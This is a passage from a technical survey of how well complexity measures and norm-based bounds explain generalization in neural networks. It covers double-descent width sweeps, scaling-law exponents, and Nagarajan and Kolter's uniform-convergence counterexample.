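The worked regression example allows a direct comparison. With 1,000 examples, $r^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the large-sample formulas give:

| Features | Effective parameters on new inputs | Intrinsic degrees of freedom | Emergent degrees of freedom | Feature-similarity complexity | Excess error |
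|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.9980 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 9,000 | 900 | 900 | 0.9989 | 2.25 |
| 1,100 | 10,000 | 910 | 913 | 0.9991 | 2.59 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 586 | 764 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 111 | 412 | 797 | 0.9999 | 0.93 |

Emergent degrees of freedom order all ten pairs of models correctly, but this is not evidence for the measure, because computing it requires knowing the errors. Intrinsic degrees of freedom get eight pairs right, and the effective number of parameters gets seven right with one tie. Both fail on the model with 10,000 features, whose error comes mostly from missed signal. Feature-similarity complexity, which equals $1-1/d$ here, gets six right, the same as the raw number of features.

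Other measures of generalization also risk circularity. A measure that uses the test error, or a large part of it, passes the double-descent check however little it explains, and a better fit to the curve can mean that more of the test error has leaked into the measure. A simple safeguard is to check what data the measure needs. If it needs test labels, its agreement with test error is not evidence that it explains generalization. Such a measure may still be useful as a unit, and Patil and colleagues use theirs to translate each overparameterized model into an equivalent small regression. If the measure needs only the training data and unlabelled new inputs, it could have disagreed with the test error, so agreement is some evidence.

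The effective number of parameters meets that condition, and Curth and colleagues tried it as a way to choose between models. They trained boosted trees with six tree sizes and seven learning rates, keeping only the combinations that reached nearly zero training error within 500 rounds. Training error could not distinguish the remaining models, but those with fewer effective parameters, measured on test inputs, tended to have lower test error. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only boosted trees.

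## Measures computed from trained networks and tested on the double-descent peak

Researchers compute effective dimensionality, prunability and geometric complexity from a single trained network and its training data, without test labels. Their proponents trained one architecture at many widths and checked whether the measure peaked where the test loss did. Others have run the same test on degrees of freedom, which describe the whole training procedure, and on a measure of how strongly a network's inputs interact.

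### Effective dimensionality

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, gives the curvature of the loss in one direction of weight space. Effective dimensionality adds up the eigenvalues after squeezing each into the range from 0 to 1:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}, \qquad z > 0.$$

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose each direction has a normal prior with variance $1/z$. If the data give the loss a curvature of $\lambda$ in a direction, the variance in that direction falls by a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+z)$, to $1/(\lambda+z)$. A direction therefore counts as almost 1 if the data constrain it strongly and almost 0 if they barely constrain it.

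Take a narrow network with three weights and a wide one with four:

| Network | Eigenvalues | $N_{\text{eff}}$ at $z = 1$ | $N_{\text{eff}}$ at $z = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100, 10, 1 | 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 = 2.40 | 2.99 |
| Wide | 50, 2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.98 + 0.67 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.83 | 3.81 |

At $z=1$ the wide network has more weights but a lower effective dimensionality, a pattern that could explain a second descent. At $z=0.01$ it has the higher effective dimensionality, so the comparison can depend on $z$, a constant that the user chooses.

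Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied the measure to double descent. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so they used the Lanczos method, which finds the largest eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with vectors. They ran 100 steps to get about 100 eigenvalues, and argued that the rest add little to the measure. Each eigenvalue adds at most 1, so the estimate can't go much above 100.

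They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. Test loss had a peak, but test error had one only after they mislabelled 20 per cent of the training images. Among networks with low training loss, effective dimensionality fell along with test loss as width grew. The Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, was 0.94 without label noise and 0.88 with it. Among CNNs that differed in both width and depth it was 0.93, and wide, shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and high test loss.

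These correlations cover only networks with a training loss below 0.1, which excludes the first descent and leaves little more than the second. In the second descent, test loss falls as width grows, so even the reciprocal of width would rank the networks well.

The logarithm of the path norm also weakens the case for effective dimensionality, since it had the higher correlation in six of nine comparisons in the same experiments. The comparisons covered test loss, test error and the generalization gap in three sets of networks. In the ResNets without label noise, the path norm had a correlation of only 0.56 with test loss, while its logarithm reached 0.94. Maddox and colleagues tried the logarithm after seeing that the path norm was orders of magnitude larger for small networks. They still prefer effective dimensionality because, unlike the logarithm, it has an interpretation.

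Not every measure of flatness did well. A PAC-Bayes measure of how much random noise the weights can tolerate had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss. Noise of a given size per weight moves a network with four times as many weights twice as far, so a wider network tolerates less noise per weight and looks sharper. Effective dimensionality instead counts the steep directions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that formal PAC-Bayes bounds can also follow double descent, so the failure does not extend to all PAC-Bayes measures.

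Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality can't explain the second descent in linear regression, and this is correct for any fixed $z$ and feature scale. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian $X^\top X$ are those of the $n \times n$ matrix $XX^\top$. A new feature with values $v$ on the training examples adds $vv^\top$ to this matrix, which can't lower any eigenvalue, so effective dimensionality can't fall. But Maddox and colleagues present a linear example, with 200 data points and a growing number of pure-noise features, in which effective dimensionality follows the test error. The fall in effective dimensionality in their example must therefore come from a change of scale or some other step in the computation.

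They also restate an exact result for ridge regression whose penalty matches the prior. With noise variance 1, the expected squared error on fresh labels at the training inputs is $1 + N_{\text{eff}}/n$. If 200 examples determine 100 dimensions ($n = 200$, $N_{\text{eff}} = 100$), the error is 1.5. But this penalty is the tuned one, and tuning removes the peak in simple linear models, so the exact formula applies where there is no peak.

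### Prunability

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, define prunability as the smallest fraction of weights that one can keep without hurting the training loss:

$$\text{prunability} = \min\{\kappa : L(w_\kappa) \le (1+\beta)\,L(w)\}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, and $w_\kappa$ keeps the fraction $\kappa$ of the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero, without retraining. The algorithm first removes 98 per cent of the weights, then removes fewer at each step until the loss is within 10 per cent of its original value. If 300,000 of a network's million weights must be kept to reach that loss, its prunability is 0.3.

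Kuhn and colleagues use the fraction because the number of surviving weights points the wrong way. In ResNets of growing width on CIFAR-10, that number rose while the test error fell, whereas the fraction fell too. They motivate the measure with a PAC-Bayes bound:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2 + \ln(n/\delta) + \ln c}{2(n-1)}},$$

where $c$ is the number of pruning levels tried. The bound falls with $\kappa$, but it applies to networks that have lost randomly chosen weights and carry standard normal noise on the remaining ones. The measure removes the smallest weights and adds no noise. Kuhn and colleagues accept that the bound is vacuous for many large networks, and regard the experiments as their main contribution.

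In a first test, prunability had a Kendall's τ of 0.65 with the generalization gap across 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different widths, depths, dropout rates, weight decay and data augmentation. Much of this correlation came from dropout, since τ was 0.70 when only the dropout rate varied but 0.16 when only the width varied.

In a mixed collection of networks, a measure can score well because it and the test error both respond to dropout, or because both follow model size. A width sweep removes this advantage, and a measure that only follows size gets part of the ordering wrong along a double-descent curve. Kuhn and colleagues trained CNNs of 32 widths on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, then repeated the test on ResNet-18s. The table gives Kendall's τ for each measure, with a standard error of 0.06 in the sweeps.

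| Measure | 324 networks, gap | CNN widths, test loss | CNN widths, test error | ResNet-18 widths, test loss | ResNet-18 widths, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Effective dimensionality per weight | – | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity to random noise in the weights | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Weight norm | −0.61 | 0.10 | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.92 |
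| Margins | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Negative sum of training losses | 0.71 | −0.29 | −0.94 | −0.47 | −0.94 |

Prunability tracks the test loss of the CNNs best, but its τ of 0.36 means it orders only about 68 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margins did better on the ResNets.

The last row shows that a measure can rank a mixed collection of networks well and still fail when only width varies. The training loss summed over all epochs, with its sign reversed, ranked the 324 networks better than prunability did, but it ranked the width sweeps by test error almost exactly backwards. Wider networks presumably fit their data sooner, which makes their sum smaller, and in these sweeps their test error was also lower almost throughout. Without the sign reversal, the sum is then little more than a stand-in for width. Compared with test loss, it would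 score 0.29 for the CNN and 0.47 for ResNet-18, while prunability scores 0.36 and 0.48. For ResNet-18, prunability thus does no better than a proxy for size. The CNN result is more encouraging. Prunability agrees better there with the test loss, which has a peak, than with the test error, which falls almost steadily, so width can't explain its score.

Kuhn and colleagues' figure of −0.02 for effective dimensionality is far from the 0.93 that Maddox and colleagues reported for CNNs. The two teams used the same training recipe, but Kuhn and colleagues divided the measure by the number of weights, included networks that had not fitted their training data, and compared ranks instead of fitting a straight line. Their experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

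### Geometric complexity

Geometric complexity records how strongly a network's output reacts to small changes in its input. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define it as the average squared size of the input gradient over the training set:

$$\mathrm{GC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\big\|_F^2 .$$

The function $f$ gives the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure needs only first derivatives, and a large batch of training examples gives a good estimate, so it takes far less computation than any measure that requires the Hessian.

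Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 128, where 64 is the standard width, with three random seeds each. They report that geometric complexity, like test loss, follows a double-descent curve as width grows and declines after the critical region, and that test loss plotted against geometric complexity forms a U. If the two curves had the same shape, this plot would rise steadily, so in part of the sweep test loss must have fallen while geometric complexity rose, as the classical account of model size predicts. The U is noisy, Dherin and colleagues give no correlation, and the sixth-degree polynomial they fitted can change direction up to five times.

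For a linear model with one output, geometric complexity equals the squared weight norm $N$, so, as with the norm, a low value can mean that the model has learned little.

Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity falls as the share of mislabelled training images rises from 0 to 25 per cent, which they interpret as a regularizing effect. But label noise also raises the double-descent peak, so a measure of generalization ought to rise with the noise. Geometric complexity may have fallen because they measured it at the epoch with the best test accuracy, before a network has fitted most of the wrong labels.

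Geometric complexity has the most developed explanation of why training would keep it low. Gradient descent with step size $h$ behaves approximately as if it also penalized the squared gradient of the loss, with a strength proportional to $h$. Dherin and colleagues prove an inequality that limits a network's input gradients in terms of its weight gradients, so under some conditions this penalty also tends to lower geometric complexity. Larger steps and smaller batches should therefore give lower values. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed both effects, although the effect of batch size became unclear with the Adam optimizer. Dherin and colleagues also penalized geometric complexity in the training loss, and test accuracy rose. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but the CIFAR-10 experiment used a single random seed and stopped before accuracy had peaked.

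*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) supports the link between the peak and sensitivity to the input. In convolutional networks, the loss, the input gradient and the curvature around the training points all peaked at the interpolation threshold. The same trends appeared on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. Large networks predicted smoothly even around mislabelled images, so their predictions were smooth but wrong for a whole neighbourhood of similar images.

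### Degrees of freedom and Boolean mean dimension

Degrees of freedom measure how strongly a model's predictions respond to its training labels. For labels $y_i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and predictions $\hat y_i$ at the training inputs, the classical definition is

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i).$$

A model that always predicts the average label has one degree of freedom, since each of the $n$ training labels moves its own prediction by $1/n$. One can estimate a neural network's degrees of freedom by making small random changes to the labels, retraining, and measuring how much each prediction moves with its own label. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) relates degrees of freedom to the expected difference between test and training error and gives an efficient way to estimate them by random sampling. On some real datasets,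 the networks had several orders of magnitude fewer degrees of freedom than parameters.

Grant and Wu (2022), in *Predicting Generalization with Degrees of Freedom in Neural Networks*, built a measure on this idea to capture the effect of the entire training pipeline, and they report that it correlates with generalization in the double-descent regime. In regression, the classical definition of degrees of freedom could not do so because, like the effective number of parameters on training inputs, it equals $n$ for every model that can fit any labels perfectly. A version that falls during the second descent has to use something else, such as predictions on new inputs or a network's remaining uncertainty about its training examples.

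In February 2026, Zhou and Landsittel's *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* adapted the classical idea of effective degrees of freedom to networks with binary outcomes. It compared the result with two other counts of effective parameters, in simulations and on real data, and recommended it as a robust measure of complexity. The recommendation concerns how to count parameters, not the double-descent peak.

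The Boolean mean dimension needs neither training data nor labels. Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, feed a trained network random inputs $s$ whose entries are +1 or −1 and flip one entry at a time:

$$M_f = \frac{\sum_i \big\langle (D_i f)^2 \big\rangle}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad D_i f = \tfrac12\big[f(s_i{=}1) - f(s_i{=}{-}1)\big].$$

The angle brackets denote an average over random inputs. $M_f$ is the average number of inputs that act together. For $f = s_1 + s_2$, the numerator and the variance are both 2, so $M_f = 1$. For $f = s_1 s_2$, the numerator is 2 and the variance is 1, so $M_f = 2$.

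For random-feature models, Demyanenko and colleagues derived the value of $M_f$ with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, in the limit of many inputs, features and examples. $M_f$ peaks at the interpolation threshold together with the test error, then slowly declines to a low level. Experiments with other kinds of model showed the same pattern. Because $M_f$ is a ratio, it doesn't change when the network's output is multiplied by a constant, whereas geometric complexity grows a hundredfold when the class scores grow tenfold.

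### What a match with the peak proves

If a measure follows the test error in a width sweep, it does more than count parameters, but the match doesn't show that it explains the error. Near the threshold a network can barely fit its last few examples, and fitting them makes its loss surface steeper, its weights harder to remove and its outputs more sensitive to small changes in the input. Many quantities would peak for that reason, much as any quantity that diverges at $d = n$ follows the peak in linear regression. There is little evidence of a causal role. In a test for one by Kuhn and colleagues, prunability scored 0.03 and the margins scored 0.18, and they conclude that a direct causal link is somewhat less likely for prunability.

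The rescaling objection to flatness also applies to effective dimensionality. Take a network with one ReLU unit, $f(x) = w_2 \max(w_1 x, 0)$, that fits the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ under the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 2$, and the effective dimensionality at $z=1$ is 0.67. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, the function is unchanged, but the eigenvalue is about 100 and the effective dimensionality is 0.99. Prunability has a similar weakness because dividing one layer's weights by ten moves them to the bottom of the ranking, so pruning removes them first. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem for their measure and compare only networks with the same parameterization. Assuming a shared parameterization is reasonable in a width sweep with a single training recipe, but risky when comparing architectures.

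None of the comparisons tests whether a measure predicts the height of the peak. Maddox and colleagues rescaled every curve to mean 0 and variance 1 before plotting, and Kuhn and colleagues rescaled some of theirs to fit one axis. Suppose the test loss at three widths is 2, 4 and 2, and a measure is 50, 51 and 50. The two correlate perfectly, although the loss doubles and the measure rises by only 2 per cent. To predict the height, a theory would have to convert the measure into a loss, as the ridge formula does for effective dimensionality.

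A sharper test would use training conditions that remove the peak. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity falls as weight decay increases, which is the right direction, but they didn't repeat the width sweep with a tuned penalty to see whether the peaks in test error and geometric complexity disappear together. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* points out that the peak is also missing from published scaling studies of vision transformers and language models, so matching the peak is weak evidence that a measure works for models trained that way.

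### The local learning coefficient

In singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights the data can't fully determine, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ serves as a count of effective parameters. The weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum occupy a volume proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so $\lambda$ describes how quickly that volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases. The local version uses only weights near one trained solution. For a loss that curves upwards in $r$ directions and is exactly flat in the others, $\lambda = r/2$. Unlike effective dimensionality, $\lambda$ does not change when one rescales the layers of a ReLU network.

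Maddox, Kuhn, Dherin and their colleagues did not measure the local learning coefficient in their width sweeps, so their results do not show whether it peaks where the test loss does. In linear regression, the training loss has curvature in $d$ directions below the threshold and in $n$ directions above it, so the coefficient rises to $n/2$ and stays there throughout the second descent. Computed from the loss averaged over all possible data, the coefficient is $d/2$ for isotropic features and keeps rising with $d$. Deep networks could behave differently because their curvature depends on which solution training finds, whereas in linear regression it depends only on the inputs. Measuring the coefficient and the test loss in the same width sweep would settle the question for a given architecture.

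### Training time and training-set size

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* also tracked convolutional networks over 4,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. In networks wide enough to pass the interpolation threshold, the loss around the training points, the input gradient and the curvature each showed double descent during training.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, tracked geometric complexity while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. In both runs it correlated closely with the gap between training and test accuracy. They scaled geometric complexity so that its curve met the gap's curve for random labels, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. They also proved a generalization bound that rises with the square root of geometric complexity and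 falls with the margin. When they divided geometric complexity by the margin, as the bound suggests, it stopped growing over the epochs and so no longer rose with the gap.

Training-set size has received less attention. Maddox, Kuhn, Dherin and their colleagues varied width, depth or training settings, but none of them plotted a measure beside the test loss of deep networks as the number of examples grew. Maddox and colleagues did add data points one at a time to a Bayesian linear regression with 200 features, and the effective dimensionality of the Hessian rose towards a limit. More data usually lower the test error, so a measure of generalization should fall instead. Dividing the effective dimensionality by $n$, as the ridge formula does, makes it fall. Once the data have determined all $k$ weights of a model, the ratio is $k/n$, which falls as $1/n$, faster than the learning curves of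 most deep networks.

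## Norm-based bounds tested on the size of the training set

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the exponents that describe how slowly the test error of deep networks falls as the training set grows. Any measure of generalization that includes the number of training examples $n$ should reproduce these exponents. Bounds based on weight norms do not, and in some experiments they rise while the error falls.

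### Measured learning curves

Hestness and colleagues trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task, they repeatedly doubled the size of the training sample, roughly, over two to three orders of magnitude. At each size, they searched for the model with the lowest validation loss and plotted that loss against the amount of data. With enough data, the points lay on a straight line on logarithmic axes. ImageNet classifiers reached this line only with more than about 25 images per class, and with fewer they did little better than guessing.

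The exponents ranged from 0.066 for predicting the next word to 0.488 for ImageNet with five guesses per image. At 0.066, ten times as much data lowers the loss by only 14 per cent. With a single guess, the ImageNet exponent was 0.309, so ten times as much data halves the error.

Changing the network or the optimizer shifted the learning curve but barely changed its exponent. In word prediction, four-layer recurrent networks did about 1.5 per cent worse than two-layer ones, but the exponents of both, and of a third design with a quite different internal structure, agreed to within about 1 per cent. In character prediction, replacing SGD with Adam lowered the loss by about 5 per cent and moved the exponent from 0.094 to 0.095. Hestness and colleagues conclude that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the distribution of the data.

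The exponent also depends on what one measures and how one fits the learning curve. The two ImageNet exponents differ even though they come from the same networks. In translation, a model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, so Hestness and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant and obtained exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two model sizes. When they chose the best model at each sample size and left out the constant, the exponent was 0.128. A fair test of a measure must therefore use the same loss and the same way of choosing models as the learning curve.

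### How fast capacity must grow

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) traces the classical slopes of ½ and 1 to the central limit theorem. Estimating the bias of a coin from $n$ tosses gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the loss is quadratic near its minimum, the excess loss is then of order $1/n$. The same holds for almost any model with a fixed number of parameters and many more examples than parameters.

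A bound can have a different slope only if its capacity term changes with $n$. Suppose a network fits its training set and its test error is $A\,n^{-\alpha}$. For the bound $\sqrt{C/n}$ to run parallel to the error, at $k$ times its height, we need

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}} = kA\,n^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C = k^2A^2\,n^{\,1-2\alpha}.$$

For a bound of the form $C/n$, the same step gives $C = kA\,n^{\,1-\alpha}$. A constant capacity gives the right rate only when $\alpha$ is exactly ½ for a bound of the form $\sqrt{C/n}$, or exactly 1 for $C/n$. If the capacity grows faster than these formulas give, the bound falls too slowly, and if it grows faster than $n$, the bound rises.

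The table applies both formulas to the measurements of Hestness and colleagues. The last column gives the growth of the best model's parameter count, where they report it.

| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | $C$ needed in $\sqrt{C/n}$ | $C$ needed in $C/n$ | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, log loss | 0.066 | $n^{0.87}$ | $n^{0.93}$ | $n^{0.69}$ |
| Next character, SGD, log loss | 0.094 | $n^{0.81}$ | $n^{0.91}$ | $n^{0.78}$ |
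| Next character, Adam, log loss | 0.095 | $n^{0.81}$ | $n^{0.90}$ | $n^{0.92}$ |
| Translation, errors per token | 0.128 | $n^{0.74}$ | $n^{0.87}$ | – |
| Speech, errors per character | 0.299 | $n^{0.40}$ | $n^{0.70}$ | – |
| ImageNet, one guess | 0.309 | $n^{0.38}$ | $n^{0.69}$ | $n^{0.57}$ |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 0.488 | $n^{0.02}$ | $n^{0.51}$ | $n^{0.57}$ |

The comparison is rougher for the three language-modelling rows because text is partly unpredictable, which adds loss that no model can remove. Fitting a power law to the total loss gives a smaller exponent than fitting it after subtracting this irreducible part.

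The last column can be used to test parameter count on learning curves. If capacity were proportional to the number of parameters, $\sqrt{C/n}$ would fall as $n^{-0.11}$ for the character models trained with SGD and as $n^{-0.04}$ for those trained with Adam. The best model grew at different rates under the two optimizers, but the measured losses fell at almost the same rate. Parameter count therefore does not determine the slope of the learning curve, even when practitioners enlarge their models along with their data.

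### Why the exponents are smaller than the classical ones

Hutter constructed a very simple learner with a slow learning curve. It memorizes the label of every item it has seen and errs on every new one, so its error after $n$ examples is the probability that the next item is new. Suppose the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, a pattern known as Zipf's law that word frequencies roughly follow. After $n$ examples the learner has probably met every item with a probability above $1/n$, which means roughly the $n^{1/(1+a)}$ most common ones. The remaining items have a total probability of about

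$$n^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

With $a=1$ the exponent is ½. After 10,000 examples, the learner has memorized roughly the 100 most common items and mislabels about 1 per cent of new examples. With $a = 0.07$ the exponent is 0.066, the value for word prediction. The set of all possible labellings has infinite VC dimension, so a VC bound for this learner is infinite even though its error falls steadily. A network does much more than memorize, and the model shows only that the data can set the exponent.

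Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, explain the exponent by assuming that the inputs lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, usually far fewer than the number of pixels. Halving the distance between neighbouring training points then takes $2^d$ times as many points, so the distance shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. If the network and the true function are both smooth, the loss between training points shrinks as a power of that distance, typically the fourth, which gives an exponent of $4/d$. By this formula, an exponent of 0.31 corresponds to about 13 dimensions.

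When Bahri and colleagues generated artificial data with a second network, the exponents closely matched $4/d$. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones did not visibly change the exponent, but adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. Both results would be expected if the exponent depends on the inputs rather than the labels. Networks with about a thousand parameters, trained on many more examples than that, approached their final loss at the classical rate of $1/n$, regardless of architecture or dataset.

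*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2026) gives a third account, based on the weight norm itself. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient training to favor some solutions even without an explicit penalty. In classification, it makes the weights grow as training continues. D'Amico and colleagues plotted test error against this growing norm instead of training time. Early in training, the curves for different training-set sizes followed the same power law, with error proportional to $s^{-p}$ at norm $s$. The norm at which error reached its minimum grew as $n^{q}$, where $n$ is the training-set size. Combining these two power laws gives a learning curve in which test error falls as $n^{-pq}$.

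The norm used for deep networks was spectral complexity, which comes from a well-known bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Across three architectures and three image datasets, the predicted exponents ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 and differed from the measured ones by at most 0.12. Predictions from four other norms did not match the measured exponents. The agreement for spectral complexity is weaker evidence for an explanation than it looks, because $p$ and $q$ are fitted to the training curves. If those curves have the same shape after rescaling, the product of $p$ and $q$ must be close to the slope of the best errors.

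Their measurements also show that the exponent doesn't depend on the data alone. On CIFAR-10 the measured exponent was 0.25 for a plain convolutional network, 0.21 for a vision transformer and 0.56 for a ResNet. Bahri and colleagues likewise found that the exponent rose with network width up to a critical width.

In these experiments, the norm increased and the error fell as the training set grew. Norm-based bounds have the norm in the numerator, so a larger norm means a larger bound unless something else compensates. The bounds also divide by the margin, which can grow with the norm. D'Amico and colleagues did not compute the bounds.

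### Bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed norm-based bounds for networks trained on different amounts of data. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST digits, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that all the networks met the same standard. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

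They evaluated two bounds, the one by Bartlett and colleagues and one by Neyshabur and colleagues. Apart from logarithmic factors, the latter is proportional to

$$\frac{B\,L\sqrt{h}}{\text{margin}\cdot\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}} .$$

Here $B$ is the greatest length of an input, $L$ is the depth, and $h$ is the width. $W_k$ and $Z_k$ are the trained and initial weights of layer $k$, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$.

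These two rates give a rough estimate of how fast the whole bound grows. If five layers contributed equally to the product, each spectral norm would grow as $n^{0.2}$. The square root on the right would then grow as $n^{0.4-0.2} = n^{0.2}$, and the bound as $n^{1+0.2-0.5} = n^{0.7}$. Nagarajan and Kolter measured growth of at least $n^{0.68}$ for both bounds.

Their training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 examples, a 256-fold increase. Over that range the fitted rates imply the following changes:

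| Quantity | Growth rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | 11 times smaller |
| Distance from initial weights | $n^{0.4}$ | 9 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | 256 times larger |
| Both bounds | $n^{0.68}$ | 43 times larger |

For $\sqrt{C/n}$ to match the error, the capacity $C$ could have grown only about 2.2-fold, but it grew about 480,000-fold.

A VC bound for the same networks falls as $n^{-0.5}$, close to the measured slope. Theorists had replaced parameter counts with norms because bounds based on the counts were enormous and wrongly increased with width. In this experiment, though, the norm-based bounds predict the effect of training set size less accurately than the older VC bound.

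Nagarajan and Kolter tested several possible repairs to the bounds. The distance between two networks trained from the same initial weights on independent samples grew with $n$ much as the distance from the initial weights did. This suggests that trained networks do not cluster around some other point that could serve as a better reference. When they replaced the margin of 10 with the median margin, which counts half the training examples as errors, the bound still grew as $n^{0.48}$. With squared loss, the distance grew as $n^{0.35}$ and the product of spectral norms as about $n^{0.32}$. By the arithmetic above, the numerator of the bound would then grow as roughly $n^{0.6}$, only slightly faster than the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator.

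The appendices to *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* contain further settings, and the results differ a good deal:

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width 128 | $n^{0.94}$ | – |
| Width 1,024 | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Width 2,000 | $n^{0.79}$ | – |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.07}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ |
| Batch size 32 | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ |

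In this experiment, the bounds therefore rose with more data only for deep networks trained on one example at a time, which few practitioners do. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as the data grew, but only about half as fast as the error when both were plotted on logarithmic axes. That the bounds don't fall as fast as the error is a more general finding than that they rise, although Dziugaite and colleagues also saw some bounds with products of matrix norms rise with more data.

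The bounds also moved in the opposite direction from test error when batch size changed. With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches gave slightly lower test error, but the bounds were about a hundred times larger for the smallest batches than for the largest. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the cause is the noise in small-batch updates, which moves the weights further from their starting point.

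### A linear classifier with no useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to the proof method these bounds share. A two-sided uniform convergence bound is a number $\varepsilon$ such that, for all but a small share $\delta$ of possible training sets, the training and test errors of every model in a class differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Since a smaller class allows a smaller $\varepsilon$, they considered the smallest class that still gives a guarantee, which contains only the models the algorithm returns on training sets outside that share. They constructed a problem in which even this class gives an $\varepsilon$ close to 1.

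Each input has two parts. The first is a signal, $2y\,u$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second is noise, $z$, which consists of $D$ independent normal numbers with variance $32/D$ that don't depend on the label. The classifier starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step for each of the $n$ training examples. Its weights on the signal are then $2n\,u$, and its weights on the noise are $\sum_i y_i z_i$, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

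Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and $D = 1{,}024{,}000$. The score is the classifier's output multiplied by the true label, so a positive score means a correct answer.

1. On a new example the signal contributes 4, because $2n\,u\cdot 2u = 4n\|u\|^2 = 4$. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 1. The classifier errs only if that number is below −4, which happens about three times in 100,000.
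2. On a training example the noise also meets its own copy in the weights. This adds $\|z\|^2$, which is about 32, so the score is about 36.
3. Now reverse the noise of every training example and keep its signal and label. The copy in the weights now subtracts 32, and the score is about −28. The classifier gets the whole reversed set wrong.

The reversed set $S'$ is as likely a sample as the original set $S$, because $-z$ has the same distribution as $z$. The share $\delta$ of training sets that the bound leaves out cannot contain every reversed set, because every training set is the reversal of another. If $\delta$ is at most ¼, the bound covers both the set and its reversal for at least half of all training sets. For such a pair, the classifier trained on $S$ belongs to the class, its test error is nearly 0 and its error on $S'$ is 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be nearly 1.

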